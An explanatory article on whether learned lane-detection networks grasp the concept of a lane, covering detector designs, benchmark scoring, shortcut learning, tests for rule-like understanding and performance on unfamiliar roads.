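# Do learned driving systems understand what a lane is?

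## What is a lane, and how does driving software find one?

Cars that steer themselves, with or without a driver watching, must work out where the lanes are. The leading methods use neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal values until their outputs fit. The examples are usually road images on which people have drawn the lines, or recordings of human driving. A network can learn to reproduce these examples very well, but it is harder to establish what else it has learned. It may have learned only what painted lines look like, or it may have learned something like the rule drivers follow, that a lane is the strip of road that traffic in one direction may use at that place and time.

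During roadworks, a lane can move while its painted lines stay in place. Suppose a crew is resurfacing one side of a motorway. The old white lines still run straight into the work area, but a row of cones slants across them, and drivers follow the cones. Few of those drivers would say that they had left their lane.

Traffic law also separates a lane from its markings. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna to make traffic rules uniform across countries, defines a lane as a strip of carriageway wide enough for one moving line of motor vehicles, "whether or not defined by longitudinal road markings". Other articles govern who may drive there. On a two-way carriageway with four or more lanes, for instance, no driver may take a lane that lies entirely on the oncoming half. Drivers must obey markings even where these appear to contradict other traffic regulations, but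 instructions from an official directing traffic override markings, signs and lights. In this sense, a lane is an assignment of road space by rule and convention. Lane markings (paint, studs, cones) are evidence of that assignment, but they can be out of date.

Road authorities try to keep lane markings up to date. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets standards for signs and markings in its manual. The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) advises crews at long-running roadworks to remove lines that no longer apply as soon as practical, and does not accept covering them with black paint as a substitute. Where markings cannot show a clear path, crews must use signs and cones to show it. The standard has been looser for shorter jobs, and FHWA conceded in an earlier edition that changing the markings might not be feasible at roadworks of intermediate duration. So drivers meet paint that contradicts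 the cones even where crews have followed the standard.

### Five families of detector

Older software found edges, the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, and fitted straight lines or simple curves through them. *Where can I drive?* (Michalke, Feng and colleagues, 2020) still rated this procedure good enough for well-marked roads in normal weather. Learned lane detectors replaced the hand-chosen edges with features that a network learns in training. The input is normally a single image from a forward-facing camera, and the final output is a set of line positions in that image. Researchers call these outputs "lanes", but most detectors return the lines at a lane's sides. Detectors differ in the form the network's answer takes before it is converted into line positions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,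 2026) sorts the designs into five families.

Segmentation is the most literal approach. The network estimates the probability that each pixel lies on a line, and ordinary code then turns these probabilities into curves. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known example called SCNN, which takes an image of 800 by 288 pixels and returns four probability maps, one for each of four lines around the car, plus the probability that each line exists. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the software finds the most likely position in every 20th row of the line's map and joins these positions with a smooth curve. Most of the method's computation goes to background pixels.

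A keypoint detector instead returns a sparse set of points, and the hard part becomes deciding which points belong to the same line. GANet, one such detector, predicts the offset from each point to the start of its line, then groups the points that lead back to the same start. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *GFSR* that if a vehicle hides some of the points, or wear has removed the paint under them, a few wrong matches can spoil the detection of a whole line.

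Anchor-based detectors start by laying a fixed number of candidate lines across the image. The GFSR detector that Wang and colleagues built uses 192. For each candidate, the network returns a confidence that it corresponds to a real line and a series of sideways shifts that bend it onto that line. Several candidates usually end up on the same line, so a last step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and discards the others that overlap it.

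Row-wise detectors cut the image into horizontal rows and pick, for each row, the cell most likely to contain a given line. Joining the chosen cells from bottom to top recovers the line. This takes little computation, and Sato and Chen, in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, cite one row-wise detector that processes more than 300 images a second. The method assumes that a line crosses each row only once, which is false on sharp bends and for lines that are nearly horizontal in the image.

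In curve-fitting methods, the network outputs a few numbers that define the line, such as the coefficients of a polynomial or the four control points of a Bézier curve, so almost no further processing is needed. In 2022, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, used this approach to run on a device much like a smartphone. But a small error in one coefficient can shift the whole far end of a curve. Sato and Chen also mention a bias towards straight lines, which engineers attribute to the many straight lines in the training data.

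Designers have built a good deal of knowledge into these systems, nearly all of it about how lines look through a windscreen: long, thin, not too curved, and heading away from the car. The basic output describes the geometry of the lines, but not the direction of traffic or whether a line is still in force. Designers can add some of what a driver needs to know, one category at a time. For example, the detector in *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) also assigned a type to each line, correctly for 95.02% of 5,906 lines in clips kept back for testing, and identified lanes reserved for vehicles with several occupants.

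### What training rewards

All five families learn by the same recipe, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,\,loc)\sim D}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(I),\, loc\big)$$

Here $I$ is an image, $loc$ is the set of line positions human annotators marked on it, and $D$ is the collection of such pairs. The network $f$ has adjustable internal values $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how far the network's lines are from the annotators' lines. Training changes $\theta$ step by step to reduce the average loss.

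Working detectors use more elaborate losses, but the extra terms are of the same kind. GFSR's loss has five terms, all of which compare the detector's output with what the annotators drew. They penalise errors in a candidate's position and shape, poor overlap with the labelled line, misclassifying whether a candidate is a line, wrong estimates of how good the fit is, and wrong labels on individual pixels.

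So the objective rewards only agreement with labelled lines. Suppose one network's outputs track where traffic may go and another's track long pale stripes. If both return the labelled lines on every training image, their loss is identical, so the objective doesn't favour the first. A feature that gives the right answer throughout the training data but not in general, such as the pale stripe, is called a shortcut.

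Lane detectors may learn more than paint, because their labels are not simply tracings of paint. Pan and colleagues had their annotators mark lines that were hidden by vehicles or worn away, judging from the rest of the scene where they must run. The annotators also left out lines on the far side of a barrier, however clearly painted. A detector that found only paint would lose points for missing the first kind of line and marking the second. The labels therefore contain some of the annotators' own understanding of lanes, and a network has to use context to match them. How far training goes beyond paint depends on what the annotators drew. For example, if they traced the cones at a roadworks site rather than the old paint, training rewards a network for tracing cones.

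A network can also be trained to find the drivable strip in front of the car instead of lane lines. Michalke and colleagues, at the car-parts maker Bosch, labelled this strip in roughly 5,000 images and trained a small network on them. On about 500 further images, its output overlapped the labelled strip by 97.6% on average. The strip is closer to the lane itself than a pair of lines is, but the score still measures how closely the output matched a drawn label.

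A detector's confidence is limited in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that in existing anchor-based detectors, a candidate line's confidence correlated only moderately (0.40) with how well the candidate fitted the labelled line, because training had used confidence only to separate lines from background. Their correction raised the correlation to 0.69. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether traffic may use the lane beside the line.

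### TuSimple, CULane and their scores

Most of this research relies on two public datasets. TuSimple, released for a 2017 competition, shows multi-lane highways. *Lightweight Spatiotemporal Highway Lane Detection via 3D-ResNet and PINet with ROI-Aware Attention* (2026) lists 3,626 training clips and 2,782 test clips of 20 frames each. Pan and colleagues describe the scenes as having light traffic and clear markings. TuSimple's main score is accuracy, the share of points that are correct. Each labelled line has points at fixed heights in the image, and a predicted point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one.

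Detectors have little room left to improve on the TuSimple test. SCNN won the 2017 competition with 96.53%, and a much newer anchor-based detector, CLRerNet, scored 96.17% in a comparison from November 2026. In *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat TuSimple as an auxiliary check under simple conditions.

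The CULane dataset is harder. Pan and colleagues recorded more than 55 hours of video in Beijing from cameras on six vehicles, each with a different driver, and extracted 133,235 images, of which 34,680 form the test set. They sorted the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones, such as night, crowded roads and roads with no visible line. Annotators marked up to four lines in each image.

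CULane scores whole lines. The evaluation draws each labelled line and each predicted line as a band 30 pixels wide and divides the area the two bands share by the total area they cover. The prediction counts as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5. For two parallel bands that means a sideways error of less than 10 pixels, in images 1,640 pixels wide. Precision is the share of predicted lines that match, recall is the share of labelled lines that the detector found, and the F1 score combines them:

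$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a few images contain ten labelled lines in total and a detector returns eight lines, six of which match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is then (2 × 0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.9 / 1.35, or about 0.67, which papers usually report as 67%. A detector cannot raise F1 much by returning many uncertain lines or by leaving them out, because wrong lines lower precision and missed lines lower recall.

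Wang and colleagues report results by category for SCNN and for their own detector, which had the best overall score in their comparison as of May 2026. For crossroads, they report the number of false detections instead of an F1 score.

| CULane category | SCNN (2017) | GFSR (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.60 | 94.27 |
| Crowded | 69.70 | 80.22 |
| Dazzling light | 58.50 | 75.99 |
| Shadow | 66.90 | 83.53 |
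| No visible line | 43.40 | 55.39 |
| Arrows on the road | 84.10 | 90.50 |
| Curve | 64.40 | 77.71 |
| Night | 66.10 | 76.55 |
| Crossroads (false detections) | 1,990 | 880 |
| All categories, F1 | 71.60 | 81.46 |

Almost ten points in nine years is real progress, although recent gains are small. Cai and colleagues' changes to an existing detector raised its overall CULane score from 78.95 to 79.09. The worst category by a wide margin is still the one in which the paint is missing. A score of 55 there is still well above what a program matching visible paint could reach, so the detector must be using other cues, which need not be sophisticated. Kerbs and parked cars suggest where the lines are, and in pictures from a fixed camera the lines tend to fall in much the same places.

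Neither score measures how well a car drives. Sato and Chen pointed out in 2022 that nobody had justified the 20-pixel limit, and that a car can stay in the middle of its lane with larger errors as long as the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. Both scores also give a line two lanes away the same weight as the line beside the car, and a distant point the same weight as a near one. When Sato and Chen simulated steering based on four types of detector, better benchmark scores did not go with better lane-keeping. If anything, detectors with higher scores kept to the lane less well, with a correlation of −0.55 or stronger. The exact figure is unreliable because they tested only four types, but the result is reason enough not to treat a high F1 score as evidence that a car is safe.

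The scores are also a poor measure of how a detector handles out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that were absent or very rare in its training data. CULane's test images come from the same six vehicles and the same city as its training images, so they contain few such inputs. Even an ordinary road can be out-of-distribution if the training set had few or no roads like it. CLRerNet scored 96.17% on TuSimple after training on TuSimple, but 52.77% on the same test after training on clips from the dataset built for *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories*. Lighting alone can make an input out-of-distribution. Michalke and colleagues had no images with direct sunlight in their training set, and in direct sunlight their network did worse than the older line-fitting method, though it had done better in heavy rain and on faded lines.

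### Where the detector sits in a car

The most common use of lane detectors on the road is lane centring, a form of driver assistance in which the car steers and a human must supervise at all times. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation. Sato and Chen describe three modules in a typical system. The detector finds the lane lines, a controller takes the middle of the lane as the path and calculates a steering angle, and the actuators turn the wheels. If the detector mistakes a tar seam for the left-hand line, the calculated middle shifts too, and the driver is the main safeguard against the error.

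Driverless operation removes that safeguard, and many driverless cars carry a high-definition map as well as cameras. The map is a stored, centimetre-scale record of where the lanes run, which way traffic moves in them and what rules apply. The car works out its position on the map from satellite signals and from landmarks its sensors detect. In the design that Michalke and colleagues set out, the camera-based detector works independently of the map, and the software combines the two only at a late stage so that an error in one does not affect the other. They do not rely on the map alone because it does not cover every road and somebody has to keep verifying and updating it.

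Makers of such maps also run detectors offline over recorded drives. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) uses detected lines to align a car with its planned route, which requires finding only some of the lines. Maps make it harder to tell what a network understands. When a car with a map keeps to the proper side of an unpainted street, the information about which part of the road to use may have come from the map, and the network may have supplied only the car's position.

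An end-to-end driving model replaces most of the separate modules with one network that turns sensor data into a planned path, and it may never output a lane line. The training objective has the same form as the one above, but the target is the path a human driver took instead of labelled lines. If the driver followed the cones through roadworks, following the cones is the correct output for that example, even if nobody labelled the lines. This matters only if the recordings contain enough roadworks, and a path does not show why the driver chose it.

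Some recent driving models build on language models. They take a sequence of images and a question or instruction, and return text, sometimes with a planned path. A model that returns both text and a path is called a vision-language-action model. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were treating language-based models and conventional detectors as the two main approaches to lane perception. Text can describe which lanes exist and how they connect, so language-based models can at least express things that a list of pixel positions cannot. They are still trained to match reference answers.

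A result for one of these systems may not hold for another, and the research is spread unevenly across them. For unfamiliar roads, researchers have mostly tested detectors alone on recorded images, with no car reacting to the output. Work on shadows, tyre marks and other misleading patterns began the same way, although Zhang and colleagues also ran openpilot and a language-based driving model, LMDrive, in simulation. Deliberate attacks have mostly targeted detectors and the lane-centring systems built around them, so their success is weak evidence about a car that also uses a map. Research on unpainted lanes mostly uses a different kind of network, which predicts centrelines and the connections between lanes, a task closer to map-making than to finding lines. Incidents on public roads involve complete vehicles, some with a supervising driver and some without, and it is often hard to tell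 from outside whether the detector, the map, the planner or the person was at fault.

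## What would show that a network has the concept of a lane?

People mean different things by "understanding", so this section asks a narrower question. When a road's appearance doesn't match how its space is assigned to traffic, which of the two does the network's output follow? We call the behaviour rule-like understanding if it depends on what makes something a lane, and so holds when appearance changes. Pattern matching depends instead on features that merely accompanied lanes in the training data. Both lead to the same output on most roads, so ordinary test scores and the training loss hardly distinguish them.

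### Several rules can earn the same score

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

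At least three rules fit those training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but the other two rules fit the pictures equally well. The usual kind of test can't distinguish the rules either, because researchers normally split one collection at random into training and test images, so any accidental regularity in the training images also holds in the test images. Only an out-of-distribution test can distinguish them. Such a test would vary the position and size of the shapes at random, so that a network relying on position or pixel count would make mistakes.

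Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

An invented example shows the size of the effect for lanes. Suppose that in 98% of a collection's images, the strip between the two bright lines nearest the car is the lane. In the other 2% it is not, because of roadworks, a closure or old paint. The paint rule always returns the strip between the bright lines. The lane rule returns the strip that traffic may use. If $d$ is the share of test images on which the two rules disagree, and a network carries out its rule perfectly, then

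$$\text{score}_{\text{paint}} = 1 - d, \qquad \text{score}_{\text{lane}} = 1$$

In 1,000 test images from the same collection, the two rules disagree on 2% ($d = 0.02$), so the paint rule gets 980 right and the lane rule gets all 1,000. Other differences between networks can easily hide that gap. A network that followed the lane rule but drew its lines inaccurately in 3% of images would score 97%, below the paint rule's 98%. If the testers instead choose images so that the rules disagree on half of them, the paint rule's score drops to 50%.

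A network could use a more sophisticated shortcut. Suppose 15 of the 20 awkward images in the ordinary test set contain orange cones, and no other images do. The network could then follow the cones when they are in view and the paint otherwise.

| Rule (invented example) | Ordinary test set | Half the images disagree, same share with cones | Half the images disagree, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 98% | 50% | 50% |
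| Paint, unless cones are in view | 99.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Lane | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So a balanced test exposes only the shortcuts that its designers thought of.

Training may not remove the paint rule, even though 2% of the images contradict it, because a network can reduce the penalty for those errors by memorising the exceptions or by learning something like the cone rule. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, point out that an easily learned feature can mislead a network even when the feature is imperfect and a more reliable one is available. In one set of experiments, they marked only 30% of the training images with a small coloured line or a faint noise pattern that indicated the class. The networks still relied on the marks, and did badly when the researchers put them on images of the wrong class.

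Newer networks have a similar problem when they have few examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, and trained a small network on them. The network solved all ten new grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three worked examples of each rule, and in 58.3% when it had 24. The researchers had suspected that a network could learn only partial rules or shortcuts from three examples. If the same is true of driving, the variety of the awkward 2% may matter as much as its size.

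### Four tests

A rule that depends only on which strip traffic may use has testable consequences. Its answer cannot change when only appearance changes, and must change when the assignment does. It applies to arrangements of road nobody has photographed, and it helps with any question on which the assignment bears. That gives four tests:

- The appearance test changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the asphalt or the wear on the paint. The answer should stay the same.
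- The cue test changes something small but relevant, such as a row of cones, an arrow or a no-entry sign. The answer should change with it.
- The recombination test puts familiar parts together in ways that were absent from training.
- The reuse test asks whether the same knowledge serves other tasks, such as predicting where other cars will go.

Image researchers have long used the appearance test and argued about it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, then a standard image network, did so 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same design on images that carried the textures of random paintings, and the figure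 rose to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

Later work has weakened the original finding. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes. Modern training raised the second figure to 62%, compared with 76% for people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which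 texture the 2018 pictures showed. On cleaner pictures, ResNet-50 had almost no bias towards either shape or texture, and the larger models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were biased towards shape.

Researchers haven't settled whether image networks rely mainly on texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape. But that experiment also used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, the format that Kim and colleagues criticise. The 2018 claim was probably too strong, and it describes the best recent networks poorly.

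The method applies to lanes better than the result does, because a lane is no more a shape than a texture. Testers should change one feature at a time and check that people can still read the altered image. They also need to know which features are irrelevant on the road in question. In the United States, for example, changing a white centre line to yellow changes its meaning, because a yellow centre line separates traffic moving in opposite directions.

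A program that returned the same two lines for every image would pass the appearance test perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues call the harmful version of this excessive invariance, and report that some image classifiers give the same output even when almost everything a person would rely on has changed. The cue test addresses this problem by changing a detail that matters, such as a no-entry sign, which can take up a tiny fraction of an image in which a passing cloud changes half the pixels. Testers can show each scene twice, with and without the cue, and award a point only if both answers are right, so a program with one fixed answer scores zero.

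The cue test does not suit every system. A plain lane detector returns only line positions, so it makes no error if its output stays the same when a no-entry sign is added. Signs are a fair cue for a system that returns a planned path, a drivable strip or a description in words. For a plain detector, testers would have to change the lines, either by repainting them or, if the annotators traced cones as lines, by adding a row of cones.

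The recombination test could use a simulator with six road layouts, five states of marking and four restrictions on who may use a lane, which makes 120 combinations. Developers could train a network on 100 of them, making sure that every part appears somewhere, and keep 20 for testing. The network would do well on those 20 if it handled the parts separately and badly if it had stored whole scenes. Mondorf and colleagues generated their grid puzzles in much this way, by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action on the selected objects. The parts of a road scene may also conflict, which grid puzzles can avoid. For instance, an officer may wave traffic into a lane that an arrow forbids, and the officer takes precedence. Such combinations are hard to design, but they are probably the most informative.

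The best trial of the reuse test also used grid puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five language models on 400 puzzles from ARC, a well-known collection. In the standard version, a model sees a few worked examples and must produce the output for a new grid. The models also had to use the rule behind each puzzle in five other ways: write a program for it, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in standard form, but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58%.

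Some of that drop is arithmetic, since passing five tasks is harder than passing one. Beger and colleagues checked this on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task once. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single task. The difference is real but modest. More strikingly, when a model had written a correct program for the rule and then got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. The model could state the rule correctly in one format and break it in another. Most of the models ran with little time to reason, and several have newer successors, so the exact figures will have dated.

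A lane detector doesn't predict the paths of other cars, but testers can freeze it, attach a small network to its internal values, and train only that network to predict them. If the small network learns from very few examples, the detector probably already held useful information about how traffic moves. Success after many examples is weaker evidence, because the small network could have learned the task by itself.

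### Does a concept need parts?

A network could pass all four tests and some people would still doubt that it has the concept. *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence's (2023) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three accounts of what a concept is. It may be a mental representation (a kind of internal symbol that thoughts are built from), an ability, or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. The third account doesn't help much with networks, because we would still have to say what it takes to grasp a meaning, and that leads back to representations or abilities.

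In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking needs internal symbols with parts that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. Their evidence included what they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can grasp that the bus must give way to the lorry can also grasp that the lorry must give way to the bus. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks, as their supporters then described them, worked without such symbols, and that a network could at best be the machinery on which a structured mind runs.

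Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. This seems right, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces such structure when nobody builds it in. The recombination test bears directly on that question.

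Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues care less about the format of the symbols than about whether a system finds the abstraction a person would. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, follow Brenden Lake and other cognitive scientists in holding that people cope with new situations largely by forming abstractions quickly and reasoning from them by analogy. For a lane, the abstraction would be something like "the space assigned to us", which a driver can apply to a beach car park or a ferry deck.

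On the ability account, having a concept is just having certain abilities. Margolis and Laurence suggest, for example, that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Since abilities usually come in degrees, someone who holds this view can say that a network has the concept of a lane to the extent that it reliably does the right things on enough kinds of road. Research on animals often takes a similar approach. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* entry, researchers often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, although some also want evidence of representations that go beyond what the animal can perceive.

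Critics of the ability account say that it cannot explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and that it explains little about how thinking works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to argue against the representation account. It can make sense to say that a program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that principle. Similarly, a car might reliably keep to the open lane even if engineers found nothing inside it that corresponded to "lane".

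The two sides can agree on every test result so far and still disagree about how the network will handle the next road. Good behaviour on a sample of roads supports a claim about similar roads. If researchers also found that the network represented the parts of a road scene separately and combined them, they would have a reason to expect success on untried combinations. A giant lookup table, for example, could pass any fixed list of tests and fail on the first scene outside the list. A defender of the ability account would fairly answer that the table never had the ability, since the ability covers new scenes as well. But testers would then need a reason to believe that a network has that ability, and its internal structure is one place to look.

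Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal state of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, after it had read the worked examples for each puzzle. They tested whether puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar states. In the layer where the pattern was clearest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. For broader concepts such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5%. So the model formed some abstractions that go beyond appearance, though they weren't mainly the ones people had used to sort the puzzles. The researchers have not shown that the model relies on these states when it answers.

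Researchers could search a driving network for an internal state that tracks whether a strip of road is open to the car, on both painted and unpainted roads. They could then alter that state and see whether the planned path changes. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation that the network has the concept of a lane.

### What one failure or one success can show

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Beger and colleagues applied this distinction in 2025 by giving three models of that year 480 simple grid puzzles and asking for the rule in words as well as the answer. When the puzzles came as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of them, against 73% for people who saw them as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended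 idea. For people the share was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a different rule that fitted all the worked examples, which was to sort the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two.

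When the puzzles were shown as images, the mismatch was reversed, and the same o3 model gave the intended rule 40.0% of the time but the right answer only 29.2% of the time. It often gave the right rule but misread or miscopied the grid.

A network may plan the right path through roadworks because the car ahead took it, so success does not prove that the network has the concept of a lane. Failure does not prove that the concept is missing either, since glare can hide a lane even from drivers who know what a lane is. Failure on an adversarial input, an image altered on purpose to cause an error, is also inconclusive if the alteration spoils the network's view of the road and not its rule for what counts as a lane.

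A single trial leaves some doubt about which rule a network follows, but ten trials can remove most of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in scenes where paint and lane disagree, a network following the lane rule is right 90% of the time and one following the paint rule is right 20% of the time, by luck. Before testing, the two rules are equally likely. One failure makes the paint rule eight times as likely as the lane rule, since the failure rates are 80% and 10%, but the lane rule still has an 11% chance. One success instead makes the lane rule 4.5 times as likely as the paint rule, an 82% chance. Eight successes in ten trials make it more than 2,600 times as likely.

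The last figure is too optimistic in practice, because it assumes that the ten scenes are independent and that these are the only two possible rules. Ten pictures of the same roadworks give little more evidence than one, and the cone rule from the earlier example would pass any number of scenes with cones in them. Repeated tests can also reveal that a model applies a rule inconsistently. In tests published in November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models they tried, solved at least one of ten grids in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Testing one grid per puzzle would have shown little about how consistently the model applied its rules. The study covered only models whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

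When it is unclear whether a network has a high-level ability, Geirhos and colleagues recommend against crediting it with one if a shortcut would explain its behaviour. They adapt this principle from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain what it did. As a warning, they describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were in fact smelling the paint.

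Human drivers take shortcuts too. A commuter on a familiar motorway may follow the painted line without thinking about who is allowed where. A fair comparison would give drivers and networks the same images and the same question, then look at where their errors fall. If a network fails mostly in clear views where the paint and the lane disagree, it is probably relying on the paint. If its errors are equally common wherever the view is poor, whether or not the paint and the lane disagree, the weakness is more likely to be in its visual perception.

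## Do lane detectors work on roads unlike those they were trained on?

Lane detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar roads, sometimes much worse. But testing a detector on another dataset changes the camera and the labelling as well as the roads, so only part of the drop in accuracy is evidence about whether the network has learned what a lane is.

### From Beijing to California

In *RONELD*, Chng, Lew and Lee (2020) tested two detectors trained on CULane, the Beijing dataset, on TuSimple's Californian highways. The detectors were SCNN and ENet-SAD, a faster segmentation network. The researchers measured the share of the car's own lane boundaries that each detector found, using a loose overlap threshold (0.3) and a strict one (0.5). False detections did not lower this score.

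| Detector, trained on CULane | CULane, loose | CULane, strict | TuSimple, loose | TuSimple, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.5% | 23.8% |
| SCNN with RONELD | 82.6% | 70.3% | 86.9% | 54.9% |
| ENet-SAD | 82.3% | 65.5% | 60.8% | 34.1% |
| ENet-SAD with RONELD | 83.2% | 72.9% | 82.5% | 53.0% |

SCNN lost more than half its score on the strict standard. TuSimple is the easier dataset, so harder roads do not explain the drop. The loss was much smaller on the loose standard, so many of the lines SCNN "missed" were roughly in the right place but too inaccurate to meet the strict standard.

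The RONELD rows use the same networks with no retraining. RONELD is ordinary code that replaces the last step, which turns probability maps into lines. It selects the most confident points, fits a straight line through them unless they clearly bend, and carries lines over from earlier frames. On TuSimple this more than doubled SCNN's strict score. Most of the gain came from the single image, since the score was still 50.2% without the earlier frames. So SCNN had picked up much of the evidence on the new roads, and the usual last step had failed to use it. But engineers supplied the knowledge that highway lines are mostly straight and don't vanish between frames.

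These are old networks, but newer ones still have trouble. CLRerNet, for example, scored low on TuSimple after training on other clips. *TwinMixing* (2026) describes a small network trained on the BDD100K dataset. The network recognised lanes and drivable areas in European cities and in fog and snow, but its accuracy was uneven.

*GLane3D* (2025) compares detectors trained on one dataset, OpenLane, and tested on another, Apollo, which has a different camera position and unfamiliar lane structures. GLane3D's own detector, which links points into lines, transferred better than earlier designs. An older detector, PersFormer, misplaced lines close to the car, where errors matter most for steering, but its F1 score barely dropped because the scoring accepted errors of up to 1.5 metres.

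### Camera position and labelling

Some causes of failure would affect a network that follows the lane rule as much as one that follows paint, so those failures can't show whether a network understands what a lane is. For example, mounting the camera higher or tilting it changes the position and slope of every line in the image.

Sato and Chen took four detectors trained on TuSimple and tested them on 100 short clips from another collection, Comma2k19. They first cropped the new images so that the road and the lane filled about as much of the picture as in TuSimple. Counting only the two lines beside the car, the detectors placed 78% to 93% of points correctly, compared with 72% to 94% on 30 TuSimple clips. The sample is small and the two collections look alike, but the detectors showed no large drop in accuracy once the framing matched.

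Labelling conventions cause a similar problem. If one dataset's annotators continue a line behind a parked lorry and another's stop at the bumper, a detector that learned the first convention loses points on the second dataset without making a mistake about the lane. *LanePerf* (2025) was originally meant to compare detectors across datasets, but differences in annotation style prevented a consistent comparison. It used subsets of OpenLane instead, so that one set of conventions applied throughout.

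Few datasets are made for testing transfer. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists only one, CARLANE, that pairs simulated with real images for this purpose. One of CARLANE's three parts combines 26,400 simulated images with 6,408 real ones from TuSimple, and another uses a model vehicle on an indoor track.

Tests on unfamiliar markings are more informative. If a detector trained on painted dashes fails on raised studs, it has probably learned what the dashes look like. Chng and colleagues name marking types and road surfaces among the differences between the CULane and TuSimple datasets, but their experiment can't show how much of the drop in performance each caused.

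### Does a lower score mean worse steering?

In their steering simulation, Sato and Chen mainly measured the furthest the car drifts from the middle of the lane in one second:

$$\max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

$L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, $C_t$ is the lane centre's position there, and $T_E$ is 20 frames. As the simulated car moves, the software warps the recorded image to show the view from the new position, so one error can lead to another.

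The four detectors drifted by 0.18 to 0.21 metres on average, even though their accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate, drifted 0.20 metres, and SCNN, the most accurate, drifted 0.21. On easy roads, a 15-point gap in accuracy may therefore make no practical difference.

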